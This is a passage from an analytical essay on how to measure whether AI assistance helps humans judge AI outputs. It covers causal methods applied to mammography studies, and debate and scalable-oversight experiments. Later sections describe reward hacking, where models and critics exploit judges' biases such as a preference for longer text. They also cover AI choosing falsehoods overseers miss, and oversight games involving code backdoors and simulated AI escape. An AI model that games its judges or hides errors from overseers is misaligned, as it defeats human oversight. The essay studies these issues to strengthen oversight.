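- choice of viewer → cancer found

The last arrow is the effect the study is meant to measure. The others create two further connections between the choice of viewer and the result. One runs from the choice back through the tag to the cancer itself, and the other runs through the reader set. Comparing only examinations with the same tag blocks the first connection, even though nobody can adjust for whether a woman has cancer, because undetected cancers aren't in the data. Comparing only examinations with the same reader set blocks the second.

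This works if cancer influences the choice of software only through the tag. But a radiologist might open an untagged examination in the AI viewer, see a worrying shadow and switch software for a better zoom. Cancer could then influence the choice without the tag, and the graph has no arrow for that. Eisemann and colleagues checked 12 statistical predictions of their graph against the data and all 12 held, but other graphs can make the same predictions.

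The graph also shows that the analyst shouldn't adjust for safety-net alerts, because they, like checking times, depend on the AI. Sharma, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2021), in *DoWhy*, show the error this causes using simulated data in which a treatment has a true effect of 10 and works entirely through an intermediate step. Adjusting for that step gives an estimate of zero with a narrow confidence interval, and the mistake can't be detected from the data.

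### Propensity scores and overlap weights

The next step is to estimate each item's propensity score, which is the chance that it gets assistance given what the analyst knows about it. With X for the known factors and A = 1 for assistance:

e(X) = P(A = 1 | X)

PRAIM estimated the probability that radiologists used the AI viewer for an examination by logistic regression on the reader set and the tag. For a pair of radiologists who nearly always used the viewer, this probability would be close to 1, and slightly higher for tagged examinations than for untagged ones.

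The analyst then weights each item by its chance of having ended up in the other group. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, call these overlap weights:

w = 1 − e(X) for assisted items, and w = e(X) for unassisted items

The estimated effect is the weighted average result of the assisted items minus that of the unassisted ones.

In the invented example from the start, assistance raises reviewers' catch rates by 10 points. The reviewers use it on 400 of 500 easy outputs and 100 of 500 hard ones, so e is 0.8 for easy outputs and 0.2 for hard ones.

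| | Outputs | Weight | Weighted total | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, assisted | 400 | 0.2 | 80 | 90% |
| Hard, assisted | 100 | 0.8 | 80 | 40% |
| Easy, unassisted | 100 | 0.8 | 80 | 80% |
| Hard, unassisted | 400 | 0.2 | 80 | 30% |

After weighting, both groups are half easy and half hard. The assisted catch rate is 65% and the unassisted rate is 55%, so the estimate is the true 10 points rather than the 40 points in the raw data. Weighting works here because the analyst knows which outputs are easy. If difficulty weren't recorded, every output would have a score of 0.5 and weighting would not change the estimate.

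An older method, inverse probability weighting, weights each item by one divided by the probability of the condition it actually got. An assisted item that had a 2% chance of assistance then counts 50 times, and a handful of such items can dominate the result. Overlap weighting gives the same item a weight of 0.98, and no overlap weight can exceed 1. This difference mattered in PRAIM because some reader sets hardly ever used the AI viewer and others nearly always did.

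A propensity model can also be too simple. PRAIM's researchers say the tag strongly influenced some radiologists' choice of viewer but not others'. A model that assumes the same influence on every radiologist balances the tag overall, but not necessarily within each reader set. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky recommend rich models for this reason. PRAIM's researchers also ran a stratified analysis, which avoids the problem by comparing examinations only within the same combination of factors. Its results agreed with the main ones.

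### What PRAIM's estimate describes

Overlap weights give the most influence to items that were about equally likely to be handled with or without AI. Of the 547 reader sets, 62 appear only in the AI group and 160 only in the control group, so they contribute almost nothing. The 17.6% increase in cancers found is therefore an estimate for radiologists who used the AI some of the time. It may not hold for those who consistently used or avoided it.

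The study put an examination in the AI group if either radiologist submitted the report in the AI viewer. In 59% of that group, only one of them did. The estimate therefore averages over teams with one assisted reader and teams with two, and it can differ considerably from the effect on a single reader. Suppose a radiologist alone finds 80% of cancers, AI raises this to 88%, and readers miss cancers independently. Two unaided readers find 96% between them. If one of them has AI, they find 97.6%, so an 8-point gain for one reader raises the team's detection rate by only 1.6 points.

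The control group wasn't entirely free of AI either. A radiologist who had just read all the tagged examinations knew that the AI had not classified any of the remaining ones as normal, and may have read them with more suspicion. That would have improved the control group's results and made the AI's benefit look smaller.

Some of the study's authors worked for Vara, which describes PRAIM as led by a University of Lübeck professor in collaboration with the company. An analysis with so many choices, revised while the study was running, gives authors with a commercial interest more room to influence the result than a simple randomized comparison would. The researchers registered their protocol and published their data and code, so outsiders can at least test how much those choices matter.

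### What the placebo test can rule out

As a check, Eisemann and colleagues repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI. If the adjustment works, the placebo's estimated effect should be close to zero. The estimated effect on cancers found was 0.8%, with an interval of −9.9% to 11.6%, which they took as "indicating no residual confounding".

The interval is too wide to support that. It is compatible with an upward bias of 11%, and correcting for that bias would reduce the AI's estimated benefit from 17.6% to about 6%. The interval's width implies a standard error of about 5.5 points, so if the adjustment left a bias of 8%, the test had only about a 31% chance of detecting it. The test would have had an 80% chance only if the bias were about 15%, nearly as large as the whole effect.

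Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe, in *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*, use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a passed test should increase confidence that there is no bias. A test with a 5% false alarm rate passes 95% of the time if there is no bias. If it would also pass 69% of the time with a bias of 8%, a pass multiplies the odds in favor of "no bias" by 0.95 / 0.69, or about 1.4. Someone who thought the two equally likely should raise their probability of "no bias" from 50% to 58%. Hartman and Hidalgo (2018), in *An Equivalence Approach to Balance and Placebo Tests*, would instead have researchers assume that the design is flawed until they show that any bias is smaller than some acceptable limit. PRAIM's test would fail with a limit of 5%.

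How the researcher constructs the placebo matters as much as the interval. Sharma and colleagues describe replacing the real treatment with a random variable. Random labels are unrelated to an item's difficulty, so their estimated effect will be close to zero even if reviewers' real choices depended heavily on hidden difficulty. This test can expose a programming error, but not an unmeasured confounder. PRAIM's description suggests that it used a more demanding placebo, which kept the radiologists' habit of reading tagged examinations with the AI. That placebo tests whether the weights correct for this known habit, but it can't detect one the researchers didn't know about.

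A test for hidden difficulty needs an outcome that difficulty affects and the AI can't. In PRAIM, a good candidate is the unaided radiologist's first verdict when only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer, because the other didn't see the AI's results on that examination. An analyst could compare these verdicts with unaided verdicts from the control group, adjusting for the tag and the readers as before. If the unaided radiologists were still more often suspicious when their colleague had used the AI, the AI group's images were more suspicious than the control group's in a way the adjustment had missed.

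### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

Sensitivity analysis accepts that an unmeasured factor may exist and asks how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. Sharma and colleagues do this by adding an invented confounder to the data and watching how far the estimate moves. For a simple yes-or-no factor, a formula is enough. Suppose that a share p1 of assisted items and p0 of unassisted ones have some hidden trait, such as an unusually obvious flaw, and that the trait makes success g times as likely. It then multiplies the ratio between the groups' success rates by:

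B = [1 + (g − 1)p1] / [1 + (g − 1)p0]

If radiologists were five times as likely to find cancer in examinations with obvious signs, and 16% of the AI group's examinations had such signs compared with 10% of the control group's, B would be 1.64 / 1.4, or 1.17. That would explain almost all of the 17.6% higher cancer detection rate in PRAIM.

The analyst then has to judge whether such a factor is plausible, and comparing it with a known confounder helps. In PRAIM, the ratio is 1.23 with adjustment for the tag and 1.08 without it, so the tag's B is about 0.87. A hidden factor as strong as the tag, but favoring the AI group, would cut the 17.6% benefit to about 3%. Few factors are likely to be that strong, because the AI's tag was extremely good at separating examinations with cancer from those without. A factor half as strong is more plausible, and it would leave a benefit of about 10%.

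One possible confounder is how suspicious the untagged examinations were, since they ranged from slightly unclear to highly suspicious. In the published counts, 3.7% of untagged examinations in the AI group were suspicious enough to trigger the safety net, against 3.3% in the control group. If radiologists working without AI find cancer in a quarter of such examinations, this imbalance would by itself raise the AI group's detection rate by about 8%. Adjusting for the reader set may have removed some or all of this effect. Using the AI's full score, from 0 to 1, instead of the two-way tag would address the imbalance more directly.

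The safety net also provides evidence that doesn't depend on the weights. Radiologists committed to a verdict of "unsuspicious" before the alert appeared, so the records contain an unaided and an assisted judgement of the same image by the same person. They saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with an adjusted benefit of 1.0 per 1,000. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, which is probably too strong, because the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Radiologists who know an alert is coming may also read less carefully the first time. Still, the safety net makes it hard to believe the whole benefit is a statistical artifact.

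### The randomized Swedish trial

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in Swedish mammography screening to AI-supported or standard reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29% (confidence interval 9% to 51%). Recalls were 8% higher with AI, but this difference could be due to chance.

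PRAIM's adjusted 17.6% is well inside that interval, but this doesn't confirm it. The interval is wide enough to contain estimates with a substantial bias in either direction, and the two studies tested different systems used in different ways:

| | PRAIM | MASAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided on AI | Radiologists, for each examination | A random number generator |
| Readings with AI | Two radiologists | One for AI scores of 1 to 9, two for a score of 10 |
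| What the AI added | Normal tags and safety-net alerts | Risk scores for all, marks on images scored 8 to 10 |
| AI scores in the control group | Calculated, and some tags seen | Never calculated |

In MASAI, the AI also determined how many people read each image, which cut the number of readings by 44%. The trial therefore measured the effect of a whole policy, including fewer human readings, whereas in PRAIM two people still read every examination. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that MASAI radiologists were also told to recall women with the highest 1% of AI scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

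The trial also stopped radiologists from choosing between control and AI-supported examinations. Before each session, they rolled a die. A 1, 2 or 3 meant control examinations and a 4, 5 or 6 meant AI-supported ones. Few ways of randomizing are easier, and PRAIM's radiologists could have done something similar.

MASAI's final results include interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. PRAIM has not yet been able to measure these. A higher detection rate doesn't show how many cancers readers still missed, and some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. In PRAIM, 0.6 of the additional 1.0 cancers per 1,000 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that hasn't spread into surrounding tissue. For MASAI, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported 1.55 interval cancers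 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The difference could be chance, but the result was enough to show that AI was not much worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

### Staggered rollouts

An organization that introduces an AI tool one team at a time can estimate its effect without relying on reviewers' choices about when to use it. Suppose one team gets AI critiques in March and its catch rate rises from 50% to 62%. A second team doesn't get them until June, and its rate rises from 48% to 55% over the same period. The difference-in-differences estimate of the tool's effect is (62 − 50) − (55 − 48), or 5 percentage points. This subtracts the 7 points that the second team gained without the tool, perhaps because reviewers gained experience or the outputs got easier to check.

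As in any intention-to-treat analysis, the analyst has to count all of the first team's work after March, including items where reviewers ignored the critiques.

The method assumes that the two teams' catch rates would have changed by the same amount without the tool. This assumption can fail if managers give the tool to struggling teams first, or if one team's work gets harder. Several months of earlier data help show whether the teams' catch rates were changing by similar amounts, but randomizing the order in which teams get the tool is better. If the tool is introduced in several waves, researchers should compare each team with teams that don't have it yet, because a team that started earlier may still be learning to use it.

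If every team gets the AI at once, the only comparison left is between results before and after the rollout. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, notes that before-and-after audits of screening programs report larger gains than the randomized evidence does, and advises caution in interpreting those audits.

Another option is to add the AI after people have finished. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (2023) describes a three-phase rollout in which AI acted as an extra reader after the usual two and flagged cases for further review. Any cancer found only through that review is one the standard process missed. Because the comparison is between two stages of the same examination, difficulty can't differ. But this measures only what the AI adds as a final check, not how people would behave if they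 saw its opinion first.

### Comparisons within one reviewer

Comparing each reviewer's assisted work with her own unassisted work removes fixed differences between reviewers, as in a crossover design. PRAIM roughly does this by adjusting for the reader set, and adjusting for each radiologist individually gave a similar benefit of 19.0%. This kind of comparison is well worth making because differences between readers seem to have been the larger problem in the recall figures.

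Comparing each reviewer's results with and without AI doesn't remove the bias from how they choose which items to use it on, and can make that bias worse. If a PRAIM radiologist used the AI for every examination tagged normal and for no others, her records would show almost no cancers found with AI and about 12 per 1,000 without it. Adjusting for the tag can't help, because she never read the same kind of examination both ways. Her data contain no information about the AI's effect, so the analyst should leave her out rather than rely on a statistical model to extrapolate.

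### What an AI developer would have to log

A developer whose staff check AI outputs with an optional assistant could run the same analysis on its reviewers. Most companies' ordinary usage logs would probably not be enough, since they tend to leave out the work people did without the tool. PRAIM had this problem with reading times, which it could measure only in the AI viewer. Radiologists there took an average of 39 seconds on tagged examinations and 67 on the others. This difference doesn't show that the tags saved time, because normal-looking images are quicker to read anyway.

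The log should include every item that enters the queue, even those that reviewers skip or hand to someone else. For each item, the developer should record a grade of how difficult it is for people, along with the assistant's verdict and confidence. All of these should be computed before anyone opens the item and stored even if no reviewer sees them. The bias in PRAIM was detectable only because the AI had also scored the control group's examinations. The developer should keep the full confidence score, and also the model version, since Vara updated its AI models three times during that study.

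To reconstruct the reviewer's choice, the log has to record what she could see when she made it, such as a flag or a preview of the critique. It should also record when she opened and closed the assistant, and whether it was open when she submitted her verdict. If it records only whether the assistant was open at submission, a reviewer who reads a critique, closes it and then submits will count as unassisted. Asking her for a provisional verdict before the critique appears would give the developer the same kind of before-and-after record that the safety net produced, though it may change how she works. The log also has to identify her and anyone else who judged the item, and store each person's verdict separately.

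None of this shows whether the verdicts were right. Experts should check a random sample of items in both groups, including ones that every reviewer passed, because the log doesn't record flaws that nobody noticed. Someone should also regularly ask reviewers how they decide when to use the assistant. PRAIM's researchers learned that radiologists switched between viewers by talking to them, and might not have known which factor to adjust for otherwise.

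Even with such records, the developer would be assuming that no hidden factor affected reviewers' choices. It could test this by making the decision at random for, say, one item in 20, with the assistant always on for half of these items and unavailable for the other half. In a queue of 100,000 items, that would give 2,500 on each side, enough to detect a difference of about 4 percentage points. If the estimate from the other 95,000 items agreed with the randomized one, the developer would have more reason to trust it for questions that the randomized sample is too small to answer, such as whether the assistant helps on rare kinds of flaw.

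## Applying the results to more capable AI

Every study so far used tasks that somebody could grade. Applying the results to overseeing more capable AI on tasks that nobody can grade therefore requires an assumption about what happens as tasks get harder.

### Four claims

Researchers who say that AI assistance improves oversight may mean any of the four claims in the table. Each claim needs evidence that the ones above it don't need.

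| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Assistance helped people judge these tasks | A fair comparison with unaided people on the same tasks |
| It helps as much, or more, on harder tasks | The same comparison at several levels of difficulty, graded in advance |
| Better judgements produce better-trained models | One model trained on assisted judgements and one on unaided judgements, both tested against an independent answer key |
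| It still helps when the AI's errors are persuasive or deliberate | The same comparison with an AI that is trying to get errors past the judges |

OpenAI, for example, tested whether CriticGPT helped people find bugs, but only assumed that finding more bugs would lead to better training.

### Testing whether the benefit changes with difficulty

To compare the benefit on easy and hard tasks, a researcher can block on difficulty and measure the gain in each band. With enough tasks, she can use the grades themselves by adding a term to the Rasch-type equation:

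log(P / (1 − P)) = θ − β + (τ + γβ)A

Here τ is the effect of assistance on a task of average difficulty (β = 0), and γ is how much that effect changes per unit of difficulty. If γ is positive, assistance helps more on harder tasks.

Reusing the graders' own answers as the unaided scores would create a false trend through regression to the mean. In the earlier example, unaided people got 600 of 1,000 questions right, and a new unaided group would score 67% on those 600 and 50% on the other 400. If the researcher calls the 600 "easy" and the 400 "hard", an assistant with no effect will seem to lower scores by 33 points on the easy questions and raise them by 50 points on the hard ones.

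Even with good grades, the direction of the trend can depend on how the researcher measures the gain. In this invented example, reviewers look for flaws in three sets of outputs:

| Outputs | Caught, unaided | Caught, assisted | Gain | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 95% | 5 points | 2.1 |
| Medium | 70% | 80% | 10 points | 1.7 |
| Hard | 50% | 62% | 12 points | 1.6 |

From easy to hard outputs, the benefit of assistance more than doubles in percentage points but shrinks in odds. The percentage-point increase arises partly because the ceiling limits the gain on easy outputs. Log-odds have no ceiling, but they can make a tiny benefit look substantial. Suppose assistance still multiplied the odds of catching a flaw by 1.6, as it does on the hard outputs, when unaided reviewers catch only 5% of flaws. Assisted reviewers would then catch under 8%. An analyst could correctly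 report that assistance was as effective as on the hard outputs, even though assisted reviewers would miss more than 90% of flaws.

Percentage points are better for measuring how many errors get through, and log-odds are better for testing whether the assistance itself is weakening. Researchers should choose the main scale before seeing the data but report results on both, because a trend that runs in the same direction on both is much more convincing. If assistance helps on easy tasks and hurts on hard ones, the reversal will appear on either scale. For two-option questions, the statistical model also needs a floor at 50% to allow for guessing.

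Researchers should record how often the AI assistant is right in each difficulty band. If its benefit fades on harder tasks because the assistant fails too, as the critic did on OpenAI's programming-contest problems, a better assistant might restore the benefit.

### Hiding the text from the judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two AIs argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge picks one. Hard questions with reliable answers are expensive to produce, so many experiments on debate use ordinary questions and withhold information from the judge.

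*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of debate using models that are now obsolete. The debaters had the text of a science-fiction story and the judges didn't. Judges chose between two answers to a question about the story, and a tool showed them which of the debaters' quotations were genuine.

| What the judge had | People | AI judges |
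|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| One AI, arguing for the wrong answer half the time | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Full story | 89% (earlier estimate) | 92.5% |

Debate seems to have closed 28 points of the 29-point gap for people. But the 89% used as the top of that gap is probably too low, because Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly.

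Much of the gain came from the quotations. AI judges were most accurate when they saw only the quotations, less accurate when they also saw the arguments, and least accurate with the arguments alone. Withholding a story from a judge is therefore a limited substitute for giving her a problem that is hard to understand. One genuine quotation can supply the information she lacks, but quoting a line of a proof won't necessarily help a reviewer who can't follow it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their strong and weak models differ only in access to information, and that the results apply only where debaters can show verified evidence.

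Withholding the text has practical advantages because the answers are reliable and researchers can remove the gap by letting the judge read the text. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared questions with and without a hidden article, using only AI judges. When the article was hidden, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than when answering alone. Judges did better still when they could read the article.

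Most of the benefit of debate disappeared on questions in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, which had no hidden article. GPT-3.5 judged more accurately with debate than without it (p = 0.037), and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference (p = 0.1). The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse with debate, as did Gemini Pro 1.5, the model also used for the debaters.

In the same study, a single AI adviser misled judges more often when it had chosen the wrong answer itself than when the researchers had assigned it one. Kenton and colleagues suspect a difficulty confound, in which the questions an AI gets wrong when choosing its own answer are harder than average, whereas assigned answers are unrelated to difficulty. Alternatively, sincere mistakes could be more persuasive. Comparing judges' unaided scores on the two sets of questions would help separate these explanations.

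### Human judges with nothing hidden

Two recent studies tested debate with human judges who weren't denied access to a story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after an exchange with AI. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser, which again argued for the wrong answer about half the time. The AIs had reference sources to cite, so some of the gain may have come from information the judges lacked. Each condition had 448 sessions, but the participants were partly different people. The average number of sessions per person implies about 51 people for debate and 68 for the single adviser.

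*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used no source text. People recruited online chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

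The 16-point gain is probably too high. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the rise may be regression to the mean. Two other groups read the same kind of debate, and before they discussed it with others, one had gone from 52.0% to 63.0% and the other from 50.5% to 54.3%. Weighted by the sizes their percentages imply, the three groups together rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, or about 10 points.

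People therefore still seem to benefit when there is no hidden text, though by much less than the 28 points in the story experiment. This comparison is rough because the tasks and models also differed. There was also still a knowledge gap, since Opus 4.5 presumably knew most of the relevant facts and the judges didn't. The questions required little multi-step reasoning, which Carro and colleagues list as a main limitation, and no outside expert checked the statements. The study also can't show whether people would have gained as much from using a search engine for the same amount of time.

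AI judges had mixed results in the same study. With debate, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall could be due to chance. Whether GPT-5.2 or the human judges gained more depends on the scale. People gained about 10 percentage points and GPT-5.2 gained less than 6, but debate multiplied people's odds of being right by about 1.5 and GPT-5.2's by about 1.7.

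Neither study with human judges measured debate's benefit across tasks graded for difficulty. They only grouped judges by initial confidence. In the COVID-19 study, debate's advantage over a single adviser was 20 points for the least confident judges and 7 for the most confident. Carro and colleagues found that less confident judges gained about 4 points more from debate, a difference that could easily be chance. Confidence is a poor measure of difficulty, since people can be confidently wrong about hard questions.

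### When a critic helps an AI judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker AI judge on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The judges saw both the problem and a proposed answer, so nothing was hidden from them. In three pairings, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. In the other two, it made no difference.

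The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. The gap in problem-solving ability between critic and judge didn't predict whether the critic helped. A critic that solved 74% of the programming problems helped a judge that solved 65%, but a critic that solved 65% didn't help a judge that solved 52%.

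This suggests a useful check before using a critic, but it is based on five pairings. The logic puzzles were also much harder than the programming problems, and different models worked on each. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate the critic's advantage from broader differences in capability.

### The gap between overseer and overseen

Difficulty can also mean how much more capable the overseen AI is than its overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this by having AI models play four games against each other. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In the debate game, a judge tries to pick the correct side. In the third game, an overseer looks for a backdoor in a computer program, and in the fourth, an overseer tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping.

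Each model got an Elo rating, as chess players do, for each role in each game. If E_G is the overseer's rating and E_H is the opponent's, then:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

This is the Rasch formula in different units, with the opponent's rating in place of the task's difficulty. An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in 11.

The team related these game ratings to general ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They assumed that skill at a game rises linearly with general ability, except that models below a certain level can't play and models above a higher level can't improve further.

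"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates that oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the backdoor game and 9.4% in the escape game when the opponent's general rating is 400 points above the overseer's. The debate figure is the least impressive, because a judge who picks sides at random is right half the time. The estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which a weak model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next. They assume the number of steps that gives the highest success rate, and every step has to succeed.

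The estimates assume that the fitted lines continue without leveling off and that the steps in a chain are independent. The models were deceptive only because the researchers told them to be. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the games are simplified and that Chatbot Arena ratings are an imperfect measure of ability.

The gap between ratings also may not show which ability is changing. More capable models won the backdoor game more often because they wrote more working backdoors, not because they hid them better. More capable judges did better in debate, but this may be because they knew more of the answers. The estimates describe how often an overseer succeeds, but without an unassisted comparison, they can't show how much debate or any other help contributes.

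### From better judgements to better models

More accurate judgements don't always produce a better model, because the model can learn to exploit the errors that remain. Suppose one judge accepts a random 10% of wrong answers, and another accepts only the 5% that are long and confident. The first judge's errors have no pattern for the model to learn. The second judge is more accurate at first, but its errors reward the model for writing long, confident wrong answers, and it may soon accept far more than 5% of the model's wrong answers. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task well.

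The best evidence that assistance can reduce this problem comes from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker Gemini model as the reward. The judge saw only the solution in one version of the training, and also saw a critique of it in the other. The model in training wrote the critique and earned a reward for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

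With the judge alone, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as the model learned to fool the judge. With the critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the correct answers. Staying near the peak matters more than the extra 2 points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and when to stop training.

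The critic also learned to exploit the judge's bias toward longer text. In early runs with no length limit, its critiques became much longer and it won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but restricted what the critic could explain.

The experiment makes the right comparison, between models trained with and without assistance for the judge. However, the judge was an AI and every problem had a checkable answer. Kenton and colleagues (2026) want to use debate on tasks without checkable answers, such as open-ended research, but they haven't shown that the result carries over to those tasks or to human judges.

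### Persuasive and deliberate errors

In most debate studies, researchers assign one AI to argue for a wrong answer, which partly tests how well judges handle persuasive errors. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became less accurate as a single adviser became more persuasive, but more accurate as both debaters became more persuasive. However, the models had been through training that encourages honesty, and they didn't choose which falsehoods to defend. An AI that wanted to deceive its overseers could pick the falsehoods they were least likely to catch. Carro and colleagues similarly describe their results as evidence about average cases, not worst cases.

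A stronger test would reward an AI, or a team of people, for getting errors past the judges, with separate attempts against unaided and assisted judges. If the attackers look for errors that unaided judges miss, and the researcher reuses those errors with assisted judges, assistance will look too good because nobody tried to fool the AI critic assisting them. Screening the inserted bugs against an AI critic, as in the CriticGPT study, makes assistance look worse than it is.

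*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes measuring how much better an AI scores by telling the truth than by deceiving. This measure is more relevant to deliberate errors than the judge's average accuracy, since judges could be accurate on ordinary questions even if the oversight method still rewards an occasional well-chosen lie.

Theoretical guarantees do not replace such tests. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained AI agents on a form of debate in which honesty should, in theory, be the winning strategy. The agents instead exploited weaknesses in the model judging them or settled on strategies that conveyed no useful information.

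### The dispute over extrapolation

Researchers disagree about how much gains on present tasks tell us about future ones. Some argue that measurable gains are the only way to make progress, since nobody can experiment on AI systems that don't exist yet. They also expect critics to improve along with the models they criticize. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) states that, for this to hold, models' ability to refute arguments has to keep pace with their ability to make them.

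Some evidence supports this view. In the story experiment, the advantage of arguing for the truth was larger for more persuasive debaters. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but the effect was smaller, and the advantage of arguing for the truth did not clearly grow on questions without a hidden article. Elasky and colleagues found that critics helped in the most capable pairings.

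The counterargument is that gains from AI-assisted oversight can depend on people knowing things the AI doesn't, and that these gains will shrink as AI improves. Recchia and colleagues make this argument about Anthropic's 2022 experiment, and ask researchers to test whether oversight methods keep working as problems get harder and models more capable. AI critics also have limits. If an AI makes an error because it doesn't understand the subject, a critic built from the same model may not notice it.

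Both sides can be right about different studies, because a person's own knowledge and a critic's explanation help in separate ways. An experiment could distinguish these two effects by varying the overseen AI and the critic independently. Suppose an older model's critiques raise reviewers' catch rate by 12 points on its own flawed answers, but by only 5 points on a newer model's. If the newer model's critiques raise the catch rate on the newer answers by 11 points, critics are roughly keeping pace with the models they review. If those critiques also raise it by only 5 points, critics are falling behind. Each comparison needs its own unaided group and answers of similar difficulty for people. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the newer model's subtler flaws for a weaker critic. They could again use reviewers' first answers to measure how much reviewers already knew.

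The evidence that critics keep pace comes mostly from AI judges and from tasks with checkable answers. When nothing is hidden from human judges, the debate studies show a modest benefit on short factual questions, but they don't measure whether that benefit grows or shrinks as models improve. Repeating the same experiment with each new generation of models would show whether it does, and would help with the problem, raised in the RAND-led interviews, that results quickly become outdated. But even a steady trend across several generations would cover only tasks that somebody can still grade.
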